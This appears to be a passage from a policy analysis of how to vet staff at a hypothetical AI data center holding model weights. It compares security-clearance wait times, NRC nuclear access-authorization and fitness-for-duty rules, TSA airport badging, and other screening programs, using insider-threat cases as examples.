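The largest change in the investigation figures is the restatement from 57 days to 90, which the council does not explain. The text of its supplement for the original quarter gives a third figure, 60 days. The council's rows also include some high-risk and moderate-risk jobs that involve no classified information, so the rows do not match the clearance levels exactly. DCSA's figures for contractors appear to cover the same April-to-June quarter as the row above them, though ClearanceJobs does not give the dates.

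End-to-end times are shorter for the whole government than for contractors. In the last three months of 2025, the fastest 90% of cases government-wide took 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, compared with 227 and 156 days for contractors' employees, according to an earlier ClearanceJobs article. For January to March 2026, the council reports 148 and 85 days government-wide. These figures exactly match its projections from a quarter earlier, which may be a coincidence or may mean the chart was not updated with actual results.

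GAO has found worse problems in older data. It checked 42 timeliness statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024, and 36 were inaccurate. Thirty of the errors had the same cause. DCSA was supposed to drop the slowest tenth of cases by total time, then average each stage over the cases that remained. It also dropped the slowest tenth at each stage, which made every stage look faster than it was. A file that moved quickly through investigation but then waited six months for an adjudicator could be left out of the adjudication average. In one example, an agency's initiation stage was calculated as 28 days instead of the correct 36.

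The seven agencies were not a random sample, so the result of 36 out of 42 cannot be generalized to the whole government. But DCSA used its method from 2020 through 2024, and the method affected 95% of all clearances completed. DCSA says it has corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onward. GAO also found that the official processing times left out up to 15 days that applicants spent filling in and correcting the form. The government planned to start counting those days in fiscal 2026, and it is unclear whether the 243-day figure includes them.

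An operator should plan on 243 days, because that figure covers the relevant applicants, slow cases and all three stages. It is an average, so many applicants will wait longer.

### How many posts stand empty

If the law allowed the invented site to sponsor its staff, and 20% of the 100 custodians, administrators and security staff left each year, the site would hire 20 replacements a year. If each replacement waited 223 days for investigation and adjudication, an average of about 12 people would be waiting at any time (20 × 223 / 365). Including the 20 days of initiation raises the average to about 13. The table repeats the calculation for the whole deep group, which would hire 68 people a year at the same turnover.

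| Wait per new hire | Posts waiting, of 100 | Posts waiting, of 340 |
|---|---|---|
| 243 days: contractors, all stages | 13 | 45 |
| 223 days: without initiation | 12 | 42 |
| 148 days: government-wide, fastest 90% | 8 | 28 |
| 75 days: the government's long-term target | 4 | 14 |

The turnover rate is an assumption, and the number of waiting posts changes in proportion to it, so a rate of 10% would halve that number. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to find a candidate, so posts would stay empty for longer than estimated.

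The shortage would affect small teams most. Each of the four custodian crews has only one spare person beyond its two pairs. At 20% turnover, two or three custodian posts would be vacant pending clearances at any time, which would use up most of the spares. If someone then calls in sick, a crew may be down to one pair. The operator could hire two or three extra custodians, but they would need clearances too.

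Government agencies have the same problem. About 250 prospective hires at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, were waiting for clearances in September 2026, according to the agency's chief (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

Hiring people who already hold clearances would shorten the wait. If half of the 20 replacements transferred in within a few days, the number of posts held up by clearance processing would fall from 13 to about 7. Finding enough such people may be hard, since few are likely to have both a current Top Secret clearance and experience running large AI clusters, and defense contractors want to hire them too.

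### What interim access changes

Interim access would help more. Nobody publishes how long an interim clearance takes for a contractor's employee. The nearest figure is for preliminary determinations, which let people start work after a review of their form, fingerprints and the most revealing records. These averaged 24 days for high-risk jobs in spring 2026. The council estimates that about 80% of workers can start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data.

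If the same held for the invented site, 16 of the 20 replacements would start after 24 days and the other 4 would wait the full 243. On average, about 4 posts would be unfilled instead of 13, but about 10 of the 100 people with the most sensitive access would be working before the government had finished investigating them.

Most of those ten would eventually be cleared. If 2% of applicants eventually fail, then about once every three years the site would give interim access to someone who later fails. It would probably happen less often, since the early checks catch the obvious cases. The more serious risk is a planted insider. A foreign service that prepares an agent will make sure that the form raises no concerns and the fingerprints match no records, which is all the early review can test. Interviews with former colleagues might expose the cover story, but they could come months later.

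The risk also depends on what the person can access. If the government withdraws interim access to a document room, the person can't see any more secrets, but a custodian who has already copied the weights still has them. The operator could reduce this risk by requiring new staff with interim access to work beside a fully cleared colleague and by withholding encryption keys from them until the final decision. With these limits, a new administrator can do useful work within a month, but a new custodian can do very little.

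### If many sites apply at once

A license condition would bring in many applicants at once. The government completed about 34,000 high-risk cases from July to September 2025, or roughly 370 a day. The last column below shows how long the new cases from 50 sites like the invented one would take to process at that pace if the government handled no others.

| Who needs a clearance at each site | New cases from 50 sites | Days of work for the whole system |
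|---|---|---|
| 20 custodians | 1,000 | 3 |
| 100 custodians, administrators and security staff | 5,000 | 14 |
| 340 people in the deep group | 17,000 | 46 |
| All 600 badge holders | 30,000 | 81 |

This estimate is rough because DCSA could hire more investigators and would not stop all other work. If clearing the deep group added the full 46 days to everyone's wait, each site would have clearances pending for about 16 of its 100 most sensitive posts instead of 13. Military and intelligence applicants would also wait longer, so their agencies would probably object.

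Adjudication could limit clearances more than investigation does. In February 2026, about 3,000 Top Secret files for contractors' employees were waiting for an adjudicator, and adjudication now takes an average of 126 days. Another 17,000 files would be more than five times that backlog. Faster investigations can also add to the backlog, as they did when investigators cleared their own queue and the files accumulated at adjudication.

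After the first wave, at 20% turnover, the deep groups at all 50 sites would produce 3,400 new cases a year, only about 2.5% of the government's high-risk total. But if every current employee had to hold a clearance on the day the rule took effect, the sites would have to shut down or run on interim access for most of a year. A regulator could avoid this by letting current staff keep working while their cases are pending and by processing the 1,000 custodians first.

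## How nuclear plant operators vet their own staff

Operators of US nuclear power plants vet applicants themselves under NRC rules, in a system the industry calls access authorization. This lets them fill most jobs without waiting for government clearances. An AI data center with no classified work could copy much of this system.

The NRC tightened the system after September 11, 2001. It warned plants about access three days after the attacks and again that October, according to NRC's *Access Authorization*, and ordered stricter programs in January 2003. The current rule, 10 CFR 73.56, dates from NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

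eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* covers everyone who enters a plant's protected area (inside the security fence) or its vital areas (which contain equipment essential to safety) without an escort. It also covers anyone who could harm safety or security electronically, "either on site or remotely". A data-center rule needs the same clause to cover remote administrators.

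The company must have "high assurance" that each of these people is "trustworthy and reliable" and poses no unreasonable risk to public safety or national security. The rule does not list disqualifying crimes or debts, or set a passing score. The deciding official therefore has more room for judgment than a clearance adjudicator, who works from 13 detailed guidelines. Two plants could reach different decisions about the same person.

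### One applicant, from consent to decision

Suppose an electrician who has never worked at a nuclear plant applies for a job at one. The company can't start vetting the electrician until they sign a consent form, which also lets it share what it finds with other plants. The company has to explain that the electrician may see the information and correct mistakes. The electrician can withdraw consent at any time, but that ends the application, and other plants will be able to see the withdrawal and the reason for it.

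The applicant then provides a personal history. Lying on it, or leaving out an earlier refusal by another plant, is enough reason for the company to refuse access. The company confirms that the Social Security number belongs to the applicant and compares the claimed identity with the fingerprint results. It also confirms the immigration status of foreign applicants.

The other checks look back over different periods:

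| Check | Period | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, study and unemployment | 3 years, or since age 18 if that is shorter | Question every employer from the past year and, for the two years before that, the main employer in each month |
| Credit | Full history | Review the whole credit report and look for misuse of Social Security numbers |
| Criminal record | Entire record | Get it from the FBI, using fingerprints |
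| Character | No set period | Question references outside the family and household |
| Psychological assessment | Present condition | Give a standard written test, followed in some cases by an interview |

The employment check probably takes the most work. If a former employer doesn't answer within three business days, the company has to record that and confirm the job through another source. If the electrician was studying, the company has to verify the enrollment and grades. It also has to find out what the electrician did while out of work. These checks make it hard to hide a recent firing or a prison term, but a foreign agent who had spent three years in an ordinary job would probably pass.

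A psychologist or psychiatrist sets the test scores that lead to an interview. Interviews are compulsory, whatever the score, for people in certain critical jobs, including armed guards, reactor operators, the managers who grant access and the administrators of plant networks. On the hypothetical 600-person site, the equivalent list would include the 80 administrators and security staff and probably the door guards.

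Such a test can't pick out a future spy or saboteur with any precision, because so few people become one. If one of the 600 badge holders were a future insider, and the test flagged 80% of such people and 5% of everyone else, it would flag about 30 harmless people and probably the insider too. These error rates are made up, but more realistic ones would be unlikely to change the conclusion. The test is useful for choosing whom to interview, but an operator would be wrong to refuse people on the score alone.

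A manager, known in the rule as the reviewing official, then weighs all the evidence together. This official can't grant access until every required item is in, but may refuse as soon as one disqualifying fact appears. A contractor can collect the evidence, but only the plant's operator can grant access. The people who collect and handle the evidence need vetting too. Even after approval, the electrician can enter a vital area only if a manager has added them to that area's access list, which the manager must renew at least every 31 days.

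The company can use the evidence to make a decision for only 30 days, so it has to do most of the work within about a month. If the invented site could do the same, only about 2 of its 100 most sensitive posts would be empty because of vetting, compared with 13 under government clearances. For the whole deep group of 340, the figure would fall from 45 to 6. These estimates treat the 30-day limit as the average wait, which it may not be.

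The vetting is fast partly because it covers less. The nuclear rule covers three years of employment history, compared with ten for a clearance, and doesn't require inquiry into foreign contacts. In a proposed revision of its security rules, the NRC (2026) explains that it plans mainly for threats from non-state actors. The rule is meant to keep saboteurs away from reactors. An AI company worries at least as much about a foreign intelligence service copying its model weights, so it would need to add questions about foreign ties and find someone who can check the answers.

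### How plants share the results

US plants put the outcome into a shared database, the Personnel Access Data System, which the industry's trade association runs. If the electrician later applies to another plant, that plant can rely on the work already done. How much it has to repeat depends on how long the electrician has been without access:

| Time without access | What the next plant has to do |
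|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Get consent and an updated personal history, and verify identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Update the background checks; the employment check can finish up to 5 business days after access resumes, or 10 if the delay is beyond the plant's control |
| More than 1 year but less than 3 | Also check employment over the whole gap and repeat the psychological assessment |
| 3 years or more | Start again from the beginning |

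This helps most with contract workers who travel from plant to plant for refueling shutdowns.

The database also includes unfavorable information about workers. A person whom one plant has refused can't enter the protected area of any other, even under escort, without passing a complete new investigation. If a plant learns something that casts doubt on a worker who also has access elsewhere, it has to tell the other plant that same day. A temporary withdrawal of access caused only by late paperwork does not count as a refusal, and the plant has to erase it once the check finds no problems.

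AI companies have no such system for sharing information about former staff. A technician fired from one data center for stealing a disk can apply to another, and a cautious former employer may confirm only the dates of employment. Nuclear employers share more because the NRC requires them to, as long as the worker has signed a release. Without a similar requirement, competing AI companies are unlikely to volunteer negative information about former staff, since they would risk a lawsuit and gain nothing.

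A shared database can also spread a mistake. If one plant wrongly records that a worker cheated on a drug test, the worker loses access to jobs across the industry, not just at that plant. The rights to correct the file and ask for a review therefore matter more here than at a single company.

### Why plants can get FBI records and data centers can't

The electrician's fingerprints go to the NRC, which passes them to the FBI and sends the resulting record back to the plant. Congress authorized this process in 1986 by adding section 149 to the Atomic Energy Act. The section requires the NRC to have its licensees fingerprint people before giving them unescorted access, lets licensees see the FBI's results, and makes licensees pay for the checks.

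A second regulation, 10 CFR 73.57 (text on FindLaw), requires the plant to use the record check before it decides on access. It exempts a few groups from fingerprinting, including NRC employees on official business and people responding to an emergency at the site. A plant can't refuse someone access solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dismissal, or an arrest more than a year old whose outcome is unknown.

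A fingerprint search is usually better than the search a commercial screening firm can offer. These firms search court records and databases by name and date of birth, mostly in places where the applicant is known to have lived. Someone who gives a false name, or leaves out a county where they lived, may appear to have no criminal record. Fingerprints lead to the same FBI record whatever name the person uses, though that record may not show how a case ended.

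A private employer, such as a data-center operator, can have fingerprints checked against FBI records only if a law gives it access. Congress has passed such laws for nuclear plants, airports and banks, among others. A state can also pass one for a particular kind of work if the US Attorney General approves it. A 2004 federal law lets employers of private security guards request checks through participating states. The invented site might therefore get FBI records on its guards but not on the 20 people who hold its encryption keys.

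A regulator would need a new law, not just a license condition, to close this gap for custodians and administrators. Congress could pass something like section 149 for data centers, or the state could pass its own law. A state law might be quicker, but a company with sites in five states could end up with five procedures.

Nuclear plants also report the names of people with plant access to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which manages the terrorist watch list. Again, this check is aimed at a different kind of insider. An engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has quietly recruited is unlikely to be on a list of suspected terrorists.

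### Drugs, alcohol and fatigue

The electrician also has to pass a drug and alcohol test before getting access, under a separate program called fitness for duty (10 CFR part 26). The program is mainly meant to keep people who are drunk, drugged or exhausted away from a reactor, but the NRC also treats the test results as evidence of whether someone is reliable.

Once workers have access, the plant tests them further at random, for cause when someone seems impaired or credible information points to drug use, and after certain accidents. The number of random tests each year must equal at least half the number of people in the program. At a 50% rate, a worker has only about a 39% chance of at least one test in a year, because workers go straight back into the pool after a test and some are picked again. At a 25% rate, the chance is about 22%.

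A worker who tests positive loses access for at least 14 days the first time and at least five years the second. Cheating on a test brings a permanent ban, even the first time, and refusing to give a sample counts as cheating. It makes sense for a vetting program to punish cheating more harshly than a positive test, since a person who smuggles in fake urine has planned to deceive the employer.

According to the NRC, 25% to 30% of each year's drug-testing violations are attempts to cheat the test. Most involve a sample that did not come from the worker's body, such as synthetic urine. This is possible because workers usually give the sample behind a screen. Contractors' workers test positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees. Both findings cover only what the tests caught, and nobody knows how many fake samples pass.

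Drug-testing laboratories make mistakes too. Plants must send them disguised samples with known contents, and these reveal unsatisfactory work every year. Some laboratories have reported samples containing drugs as clean because staff did not follow procedure or mixed chemicals badly. A few laboratories serve many plants, so one error can affect much of the industry.

Part 26 also limits working hours for operators, guards, certain maintenance workers and some others. They may work no more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days, with required breaks between shifts. Plants can choose to hold the average to 54 hours a week instead of scheduling a minimum number of days off. A plant may waive the limits if it needs to prevent or fix a safety or security problem. The NRC reports that waivers have become rarer since the limits took effect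 in 2009.

Most of this program would be hard to justify at a data center, because an impaired server technician might damage an expensive machine, while an impaired reactor operator could endanger people living nearby. Random testing at the nuclear rate would mean about 300 tests a year at the hypothetical site, and it would mostly catch people who use cannabis on weekends. It would also drive away some engineers whom AI companies compete to hire. Drug use can expose a person to blackmail or debt, but a credit check and an interview address those risks more directly.

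Two parts are worth keeping. Testing for cause makes sense for guards and for engineers who work with high-voltage power, because impairment in those jobs can injure someone. Limits on hours make sense for anyone who can delete a model or open a door alone, since tired people make mistakes and approve things without reading them. The limits would also reveal understaffing. The site's four custodian crews cover 168 hours a week, an average of 42 hours each. If vacancies left only three crews, the average would rise to 56, above the 54-hour limit.

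### What the insider cases show

Sharif Mobley, a US citizen from New Jersey, worked as a laborer for contractors at several nuclear plants in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland between 2002 and 2008. He passed the screening for unescorted access. In 2010 Yemeni authorities detained him on suspicion of links to al-Qaeda and then accused him of killing a guard while trying to escape from a hospital. No evidence emerged that he had harmed any of the plants.

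The checks at hiring probably could not have flagged him. He had no disqualifying record, and neither a credit report nor a former employer is likely to reveal a person's politics. A watch list would have helped only if the government already suspected him. According to press accounts after his arrest, he had made militant remarks to coworkers. If so, they were best placed to notice a change. Plants do train staff to report worrying behavior, but this can catch people only after they have access, and only if coworkers speak up.

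In 1979, two trainee operators at the Surry plant in Virginia poured a corrosive chemical over new fuel assemblies. They said they wanted to expose poor security. The case predates the present rules, but those rules might not have stopped them. Criminal and credit records don't show that a person would damage equipment to make a point. An interview might uncover a grievance, if the applicant already had one and was willing to admit it.

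The case closest to a data center's problem happened at Belgium's Doel plant in August 2014, when somebody drained the lubricating oil from a turbine, which wrecked it and kept the reactor offline for about four months. Investigators suspected an insider, but the authorities have never publicly named a culprit. The turbine is in the conventional, electricity-generating part of the plant, and the sabotage released no radiation. A person who shuts off a data center's cooling could do the same kind of damage. Better logs and a second person in the room would probably have done more to prevent or solve the Doel sabotage than a deeper background check.

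Well-known cases can't show how often vetting succeeds, because would-be saboteurs who were turned away, or who never applied because of the fingerprinting, go unrecorded. The cases do suggest that operators should expect vetting at hiring to catch false identities, recent crimes and money trouble, but not to detect ideological conviction or anger that develops later.

### The 2026 proposal to loosen the rules

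On June 26, 2026, the NRC proposed to relax much of this system. The proposal carries out Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, in which President Trump told the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens and concentrate on credible risks. The main changes to vetting at hiring, drug testing and audits are these:

| Subject | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Plant must validate the Social Security number and, for foreigners, immigration status | Rule no longer prescribes methods; guidance keeps some of them |
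| Random tests, most plant employees | 50% a year | 25% a year |
| Random tests, reactor operators, guards and key supervisors | 50% a year | 50% a year |
| Audits of a plant's own vetting program | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |
| Audits of contractors that do vetting work off site | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Keeping vetting records after access ends | 5 years | 3 years |
| Psychological assessment | Everyone with unescorted access | None at a plant with no achievable sabotage target |

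The company would have to have "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance". This may change little, because the NRC decided in 2016 that the two terms mean the same in practice and that security rules should not aim for zero risk.

Parts of the proposal are stricter than the current rule. Plants could use saliva for every kind of drug test, which would stop workers from substituting fake urine, because a collector watches them give the sample. A worker who admits taking someone else's prescription drug would also fail the test, whereas now the result counts as positive only if a doctor finds clinical signs of abuse.

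The proposal is not yet final, though comments closed on July 27. In February, NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final rule for November 23. By September the expected date had moved to January 12, 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under Executive Order 14300. Anyone copying the nuclear model now should use the text in force and check again after January.

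Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, argues in a press release that the current rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". The agency's evidence is strongest on drug testing, where about 35 years of results show that plants' own employees seldom test positive and very rarely cheat on the tests. The agency estimates that the whole proposal, including parts unrelated to vetting, would save about $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry. The law firm Pillsbury reads the fitness-for-duty changes as an attempt to cut costs while keeping the program's core aims.

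The drug-testing record is less conclusive than it looks, because it comes from plants with a 50% annual random testing rate. Some employees may stay clean because they expect a test. At a 25% rate, a regular user's chance of going three years without one would rise from about 22% to 47%. The NRC could handle this uncertainty better by adopting the Department of Transportation's approach. The department lets an industry's random testing rate fall to 25% while few workers test positive, and raises it again if the positive rate climbs, as it did for truck drivers in 2020.

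Loosening the identity rule seems riskier. The NRC would keep some methods in its guidance, such as checking a foreigner's immigration status against independent sources, and it had only recently issued a notice on how to do that. But guidance does not bind a plant as a regulation does. Checking identity is also one of the few steps that can stop a planted insider, such as a North Korean operative with a stolen identity, before they gain access. A data-center rule should require identity checks, even if it leaves the method to the operator.

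The case for fewer audits depends on inspections. The NRC says that plants would still have to review their programs and that its own inspectors would still oversee them. Yet the agency is cutting inspections as well. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that it is retiring 8 of its 11 security inspection procedures, including those for access authorization and fitness for duty, and moving their most important parts into two new ones. Annual hours of routine security inspection would fall from 287 to between 149 and 170, a cut of 41% to 48%. The NRC says inspectors will still look closely at a sample of work on access control and fitness for duty. Either change alone might be harmless, but with both in place, if a plant's screening contractor started skipping reference checks, the lapse could go undetected for longer.

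Ending psychological assessments at some plants is easier to defend, because it depends on how much damage an insider could do. The NRC defines an achievable target set as equipment that attackers of the strength it plans for could disable, releasing radiation above set limits before anyone could prevent it. A plant whose design leaves no such target could use the lighter program in eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, which the NRC wrote for advanced reactors. The plant would have to show that it has no such target without relying on guards, alarms or quick action by its operators.

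A data-center rule could use the same test. If chips never expose readable weights, even to a technician with tools and plenty of time, the operator could ask for lighter vetting of technicians. An operator that relies on escorts, cameras or a second person's approval could not, because those protections fail if someone leaves a post or ignores an alarm. This test is stricter than the job-grading method used for the invented site, where an escort was enough to put 260 people in the basic group. It would suit decisions about a whole class of jobs, such as the 200 technicians, where one wrong assumption about the hardware would lower the vetting standard for all of them.

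## Airport badges and other programs that split the work with government

A nuclear plant gets some records from the government but does most of the vetting itself. At US airports, the government does more. The airport checks a worker's documents and criminal history, while the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) searches terrorism and immigration records that no private employer may see. Either can deny the worker a badge. An AI data center could use a similar arrangement.

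TSA estimated in 2019 that about 1.8 million people had unescorted access to restricted areas at some 430 commercial airports, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020). That figure includes flight crews and government staff. *GAO Weighs In on Airport Worker Screening*, an HSToday article on a later GAO review, repeats it.

### How an airport worker gets a badge

When a contractor hires a baggage handler and asks the airport for a badge, 49 CFR part 1542 (eCFR's *Airport Security*) requires the airport to check two forms of identification, at least one issued by a government and at least one with a photo. The handler signs a declaration that they have committed none of the disqualifying crimes listed on the form. Lying on the form is a federal crime. The airport then fingerprints the handler under direct observation, checks that they may work in the United States and sends the file to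 TSA.

TSA passes the fingerprints to the FBI and returns any criminal record to the airport, which decides whether it contains a disqualifying crime. TSA also compares the handler's details with the terrorist watch list and, if the handler was born abroad, checks their immigration status. It then gives the airport a passing score or tells it to refuse the badge. TSA repeats the watch-list comparison every time the list changes, which can happen many times a day, according to *TSA Can Improve Aviation Worker Vetting* (2015), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

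Sometimes another agency asks TSA not to refuse someone, because a refusal could disrupt an open investigation. An airport could therefore unknowingly give a suspect a badge. This would be more dangerous at a data center, where a suspect with access to model weights might need only one night to copy them. A data-center rule should let the government ask the operator to restrict a suspect's access without explaining why.

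There seems to be no published national average for processing times. Airport badging offices commonly tell applicants to allow anywhere from a few days to two or three weeks, or longer if someone has to resolve an old arrest or an immigration question. With a two-week wait, vetting would on average leave less than one of the hypothetical 600-person site's 100 most sensitive posts empty, and about 3 of the 340 posts in its deep group. With government clearances, those figures would be 13 and 45.

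An airline can also check its own employees and certify to the airport that they passed. If the airport accepts the certificate, it can't demand to see the employees' criminal records.

### A fixed list of crimes

The airport's part of the decision is quick because the rule lists the crimes that disqualify an applicant. The list has 28 entries, and 13 of them are specific to aviation:

| Group | Crimes on the list |
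|---|---|
| Aviation | Hijacking, destroying an aircraft, interfering with a crew, carrying a weapon aboard, unlawfully entering a secure airport area, and others |
| National security | Espionage, sedition, treason |
| Violence | Murder, assault with intent to murder, kidnapping, rape or aggravated sexual abuse, armed robbery, felony arson, felony aggravated assault, any felony involving a threat |
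| Weapons and drugs | Unlawful possession, use or sale of a weapon or explosive; distributing drugs; felonies involving making, importing or possessing them |
| Money and property | Extortion, unarmed robbery if a felony, and felonies involving theft, burglary, fraud, bribery, stolen goods or willful destruction |
| Attempts | Attempting or conspiring to commit any crime on the list |

A conviction or a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity counts if it came in the 10 years before the application or while the person held a badge. An arrest alone does not disqualify anyone, but if the record doesn't show how the case ended, the airport must find out before it issues a badge.

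A clerk can apply this list in minutes, and two airports should reach the same answer about the same person. Applicants can read the list before they apply, and a refused applicant knows which record to challenge. A clearance adjudicator or a nuclear plant's reviewing official weighs the whole person. That takes longer and the outcome is harder to predict, but the official can forgive a foolish crime at 19 or refuse someone who has never been convicted.

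The 10-year limit runs from conviction, not release, so a person convicted of espionage 11 years ago could leave prison this month and pass the airport's check, although TSA might still object. In the FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of 2016, Congress told TSA to propose a 15-year period and to disqualify anyone released within the past five years after serving time for a listed crime. In August 2024, a federal regulatory agenda on govinfo listed a revision of the badge-vetting rules as a long-term action, and in June 2026 the limit was still 10 years.

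Checking a longer period of criminal history would not help with the dangers that worry an AI company most. A weight custodian who owes a casino $200,000 has committed no crime, and neither has an administrator whose parents abroad have started getting visits from the local security service. Court records also don't show anger over a missed promotion. A list of disqualifying crimes was unlikely to flag the ground service agent who, in 2018, used his badge access at Seattle-Tacoma airport to board an empty 76-seat plane, took off alone and crashed on an island.

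A data center would also need a different list of disqualifying crimes. The airport rule would probably cover theft of trade secrets as a felony involving theft, but it does not separately list computer intrusion or export-control violations. A list suited to these jobs could work well as a minimum standard for everyone at the invented site. It might be enough for the criminal-record part of basic vetting, but the 340 people in the deep group would still need the fuller investigation.

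### The 73 badge holders TSA did not know about

The 2015 audit tested how well the government does its share of the vetting. The inspector general asked the National Counterterrorism Center to compare over 900,000 active airport workers with the center's database of people linked to terrorism. It found 73 badge holders with terrorism-related codes whom TSA had not identified. They worked for major airlines, airport vendors and other employers.

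TSA missed these 73 people because the policy on sharing watch-list data did not allow it to receive their category codes, not because its matching software failed. Some of the codes existed only in the larger database, which holds records that don't meet the standard for the watch list, so a code is weaker evidence than a place on the list. Roth (2016), then the inspector general, told Congress in *Securing Our Skies* that TSA had later reviewed all 73 and concluded that none was a threat to transportation. He still considered the missing records a risk.

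The finding concerned about one badge holder in 12,000, and the auditors judged TSA's terrorism checks "generally effective". But the case shows why a data-center rule, or the law behind it, should name the databases to be checked. A rule that requires only a check by "the government" may send applicants to an agency that can't see the relevant files. For staff with access to model weights, those files would be counterintelligence records more than terrorist watch lists.

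DHS OIG found more serious weaknesses in the work TSA left to airports. TSA depended on 467 airports and air carriers to judge criminal records, and its annual inspections covered as few as 1% of workers' files at some larger airports. Inspectors usually saw photocopies, which make forgeries harder to spot. Since 2004, TSA had questioned the immigration status of nearly 29,000 applicants whom airports had already approved to work, and it eventually refused over 4,800 of them.

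Bad data also weakened the government's checks. About 87,000 active workers had no Social Security number on file. TSA's software relied on the number as strong evidence of a match, but TSA had no authority to require it. Another 75,000 records for foreign citizens had no passport number. Over 300 records had only an initial for the first name, and a search for a name like "J. Smith" will return many wrong people and may miss the right one.

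By February 2016, TSA had completed three of the audit's six recommendations. It had acted on the missing terrorism records, though the details are not public. Inspectors had to look at original documents, and airports had new guidance on deactivating badges when a worker's permission to work expired. According to a congressional report quoted by HSToday, TSA got more intelligence data only after pressure from Congress and the media, and some TSA officials said they needed still more.

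Three recommendations were still open, on data quality, immigration checks and repeat criminal checks. At the time, airports mostly relied on workers to report their own new convictions within 24 hours, and workers who did so could lose their jobs. TSA later required a new criminal check every two years and then enrollment in Rap Back, the FBI's alert service for new criminal records, according to the Federal Register's *Recordkeeping Requirements for Criminal History Record Checks; Airport and Aircraft Operator Security* (2025).

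TSA took longer to address identity data. It proposed only in December 2025 that airports get applicants' consent to verify their Social Security numbers with the Social Security Administration, according to *TSA Issues Two Proposed National Amendments for Notice and Comment* (2025) by AAAE, a trade association of airport executives.

Dividing the work also creates gaps at the handoffs between organizations. In July 2026, TSA told airports that it was seeing more badges activated before it had finished its vetting, according to AAAE's *Summary of TSA's July Conference Call for Airport Stakeholders* (2026). It had also found many cases in which active badge holders dropped out of TSA's vetting when an airport changed its badging software. Badging offices generally noticed only when the badge came up for renewal, up to two years later. A data center can prevent the first error by programming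 its doors to reject any badge without a government approval on file. It could catch the second by comparing its list of badge holders with the government's every night.

### Lost badges and smuggling

Vetting is of little use if someone else can use the badge, or if it still works after its owner has left. DHS OIG's *TSA Could Improve Its Oversight of Airport Controls over Access Media Badges* (2016) compared active badges at 24 airports with staff lists from three randomly chosen employers at each airport. It found 62 active badges that belonged to people who had left, including one who had lost the job 10 months earlier. Employers had collected some of these badges, but former employees could still have used others to enter restricted areas.

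The public version of the report omits how many airports failed, and three employers per airport is too small a sample to estimate a national rate. But nearly all the failures occurred because the employer had not promptly told the airport that someone had left. The invented site could easily have this problem, because contractors employ 150 of its 600 badge holders.

TSA requires an airport to reissue all the badges for a restricted area if more than 5% of them are lost, stolen or unaccounted for. When TSA inspected 317 airports in 2015, it found 33 areas over the limit. Some airports had missed this because they calculated the percentage across the whole airport rather than for each area. If the invented site made the same mistake, it could lose the badges of all 20 custodians and report a loss rate of only 3.3%. Even when calculated correctly, a 5% limit seems too generous for a server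 hall, where a single working badge in the wrong hands could be enough. Atlanta's airport lost track of over 1,400 badges in two years, according to press reports that the auditors cite.

Port workers carry a similar card, and TSA does their background checks. About 2 million people held one in June 2025. GAO found a risk that people with revoked cards could still get into port facilities.

Most of the insider cases GAO lists involve people who used valid access to smuggle goods. Baggage handlers in Oakland carried marijuana past security for three years and handed it to passengers. In Atlanta, an airline employee brought in guns, which a former worker then took to New York in carry-on luggage. An FBI operation at Dallas-Fort Worth caught a group of airline employees who believed they were smuggling methamphetamine. One of them offered to smuggle explosives too. A data-center technician who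 agrees to smuggle out a disk for money would be much like these employees, and might also have a clean record when hired.

GAO chose these cases as examples, so they don't show how common smuggling is. From fiscal 2017 to 2019, TSA's insider-threat unit received an average of 138 referrals a month and accepted about 14 a month for investigation. That is about one investigation a year for every 10,700 people with access. The true rate of misconduct is presumably higher, since the count leaves out misconduct that nobody reported and cases that local officials had already handled.

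Airports can't rely on vetting to stop smuggling, so TSA also wants them to search workers. In 2023 it amended every airport's security program to require random inspections of workers before they enter secured areas. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, noted that TSA had invited only airport operators to comment, and ordered the agency to go through the normal rulemaking process. TSA was still drafting the proposal in July 2026. An AI regulator that adds a vetting duty to every license by letter could face the same legal problem.

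### Power grids, Australia and the European Union

Three other programs divide the work differently:

| Program | Who sees the records | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|
| US airport badges | The airport sees criminal records; TSA sees terrorism and immigration records | Both, since either can block a badge |
| US power grid (CIP-004) | The utility or its screening firm | The utility, by its own criteria |
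| Australian critical infrastructure (AusCheck) | Government agencies, which send the operator a result | The operator |
| EU critical entities (Article 14) | National authorities; national law settles what the operator sees | National law settles this |

The US power-grid standard, CIP-004, gives the government the smallest role. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes and enforces it under federal oversight. Before giving anyone electronic access or unescorted physical access to the most important control systems, the utility must confirm the person's identity and check seven years of criminal history. The check covers where the person lives now and anywhere else they lived for six months or more during those seven years. The utility repeats it at least every seven years.

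CIP-004 has no list of disqualifying crimes and gives utilities no right to search FBI or intelligence records. A regulator could impose a similar rule on data centers fairly quickly, because no agency would have to open its files. But the operator would learn little that an ordinary commercial background check doesn't already show.

AusCheck, part of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, coordinates background checks by several agencies. An operator of critical infrastructure must identify its critical workers, meaning people who have access to essential components and whose absence or compromise could seriously damage the site. The operator must also assess whether these workers are suitable, and may use AusCheck to do so. The check covers identity, criminal history and the right to work, and includes a security assessment by ASIO, the domestic intelligence service. AusCheck reports the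 result to the operator, which decides whether to grant access.

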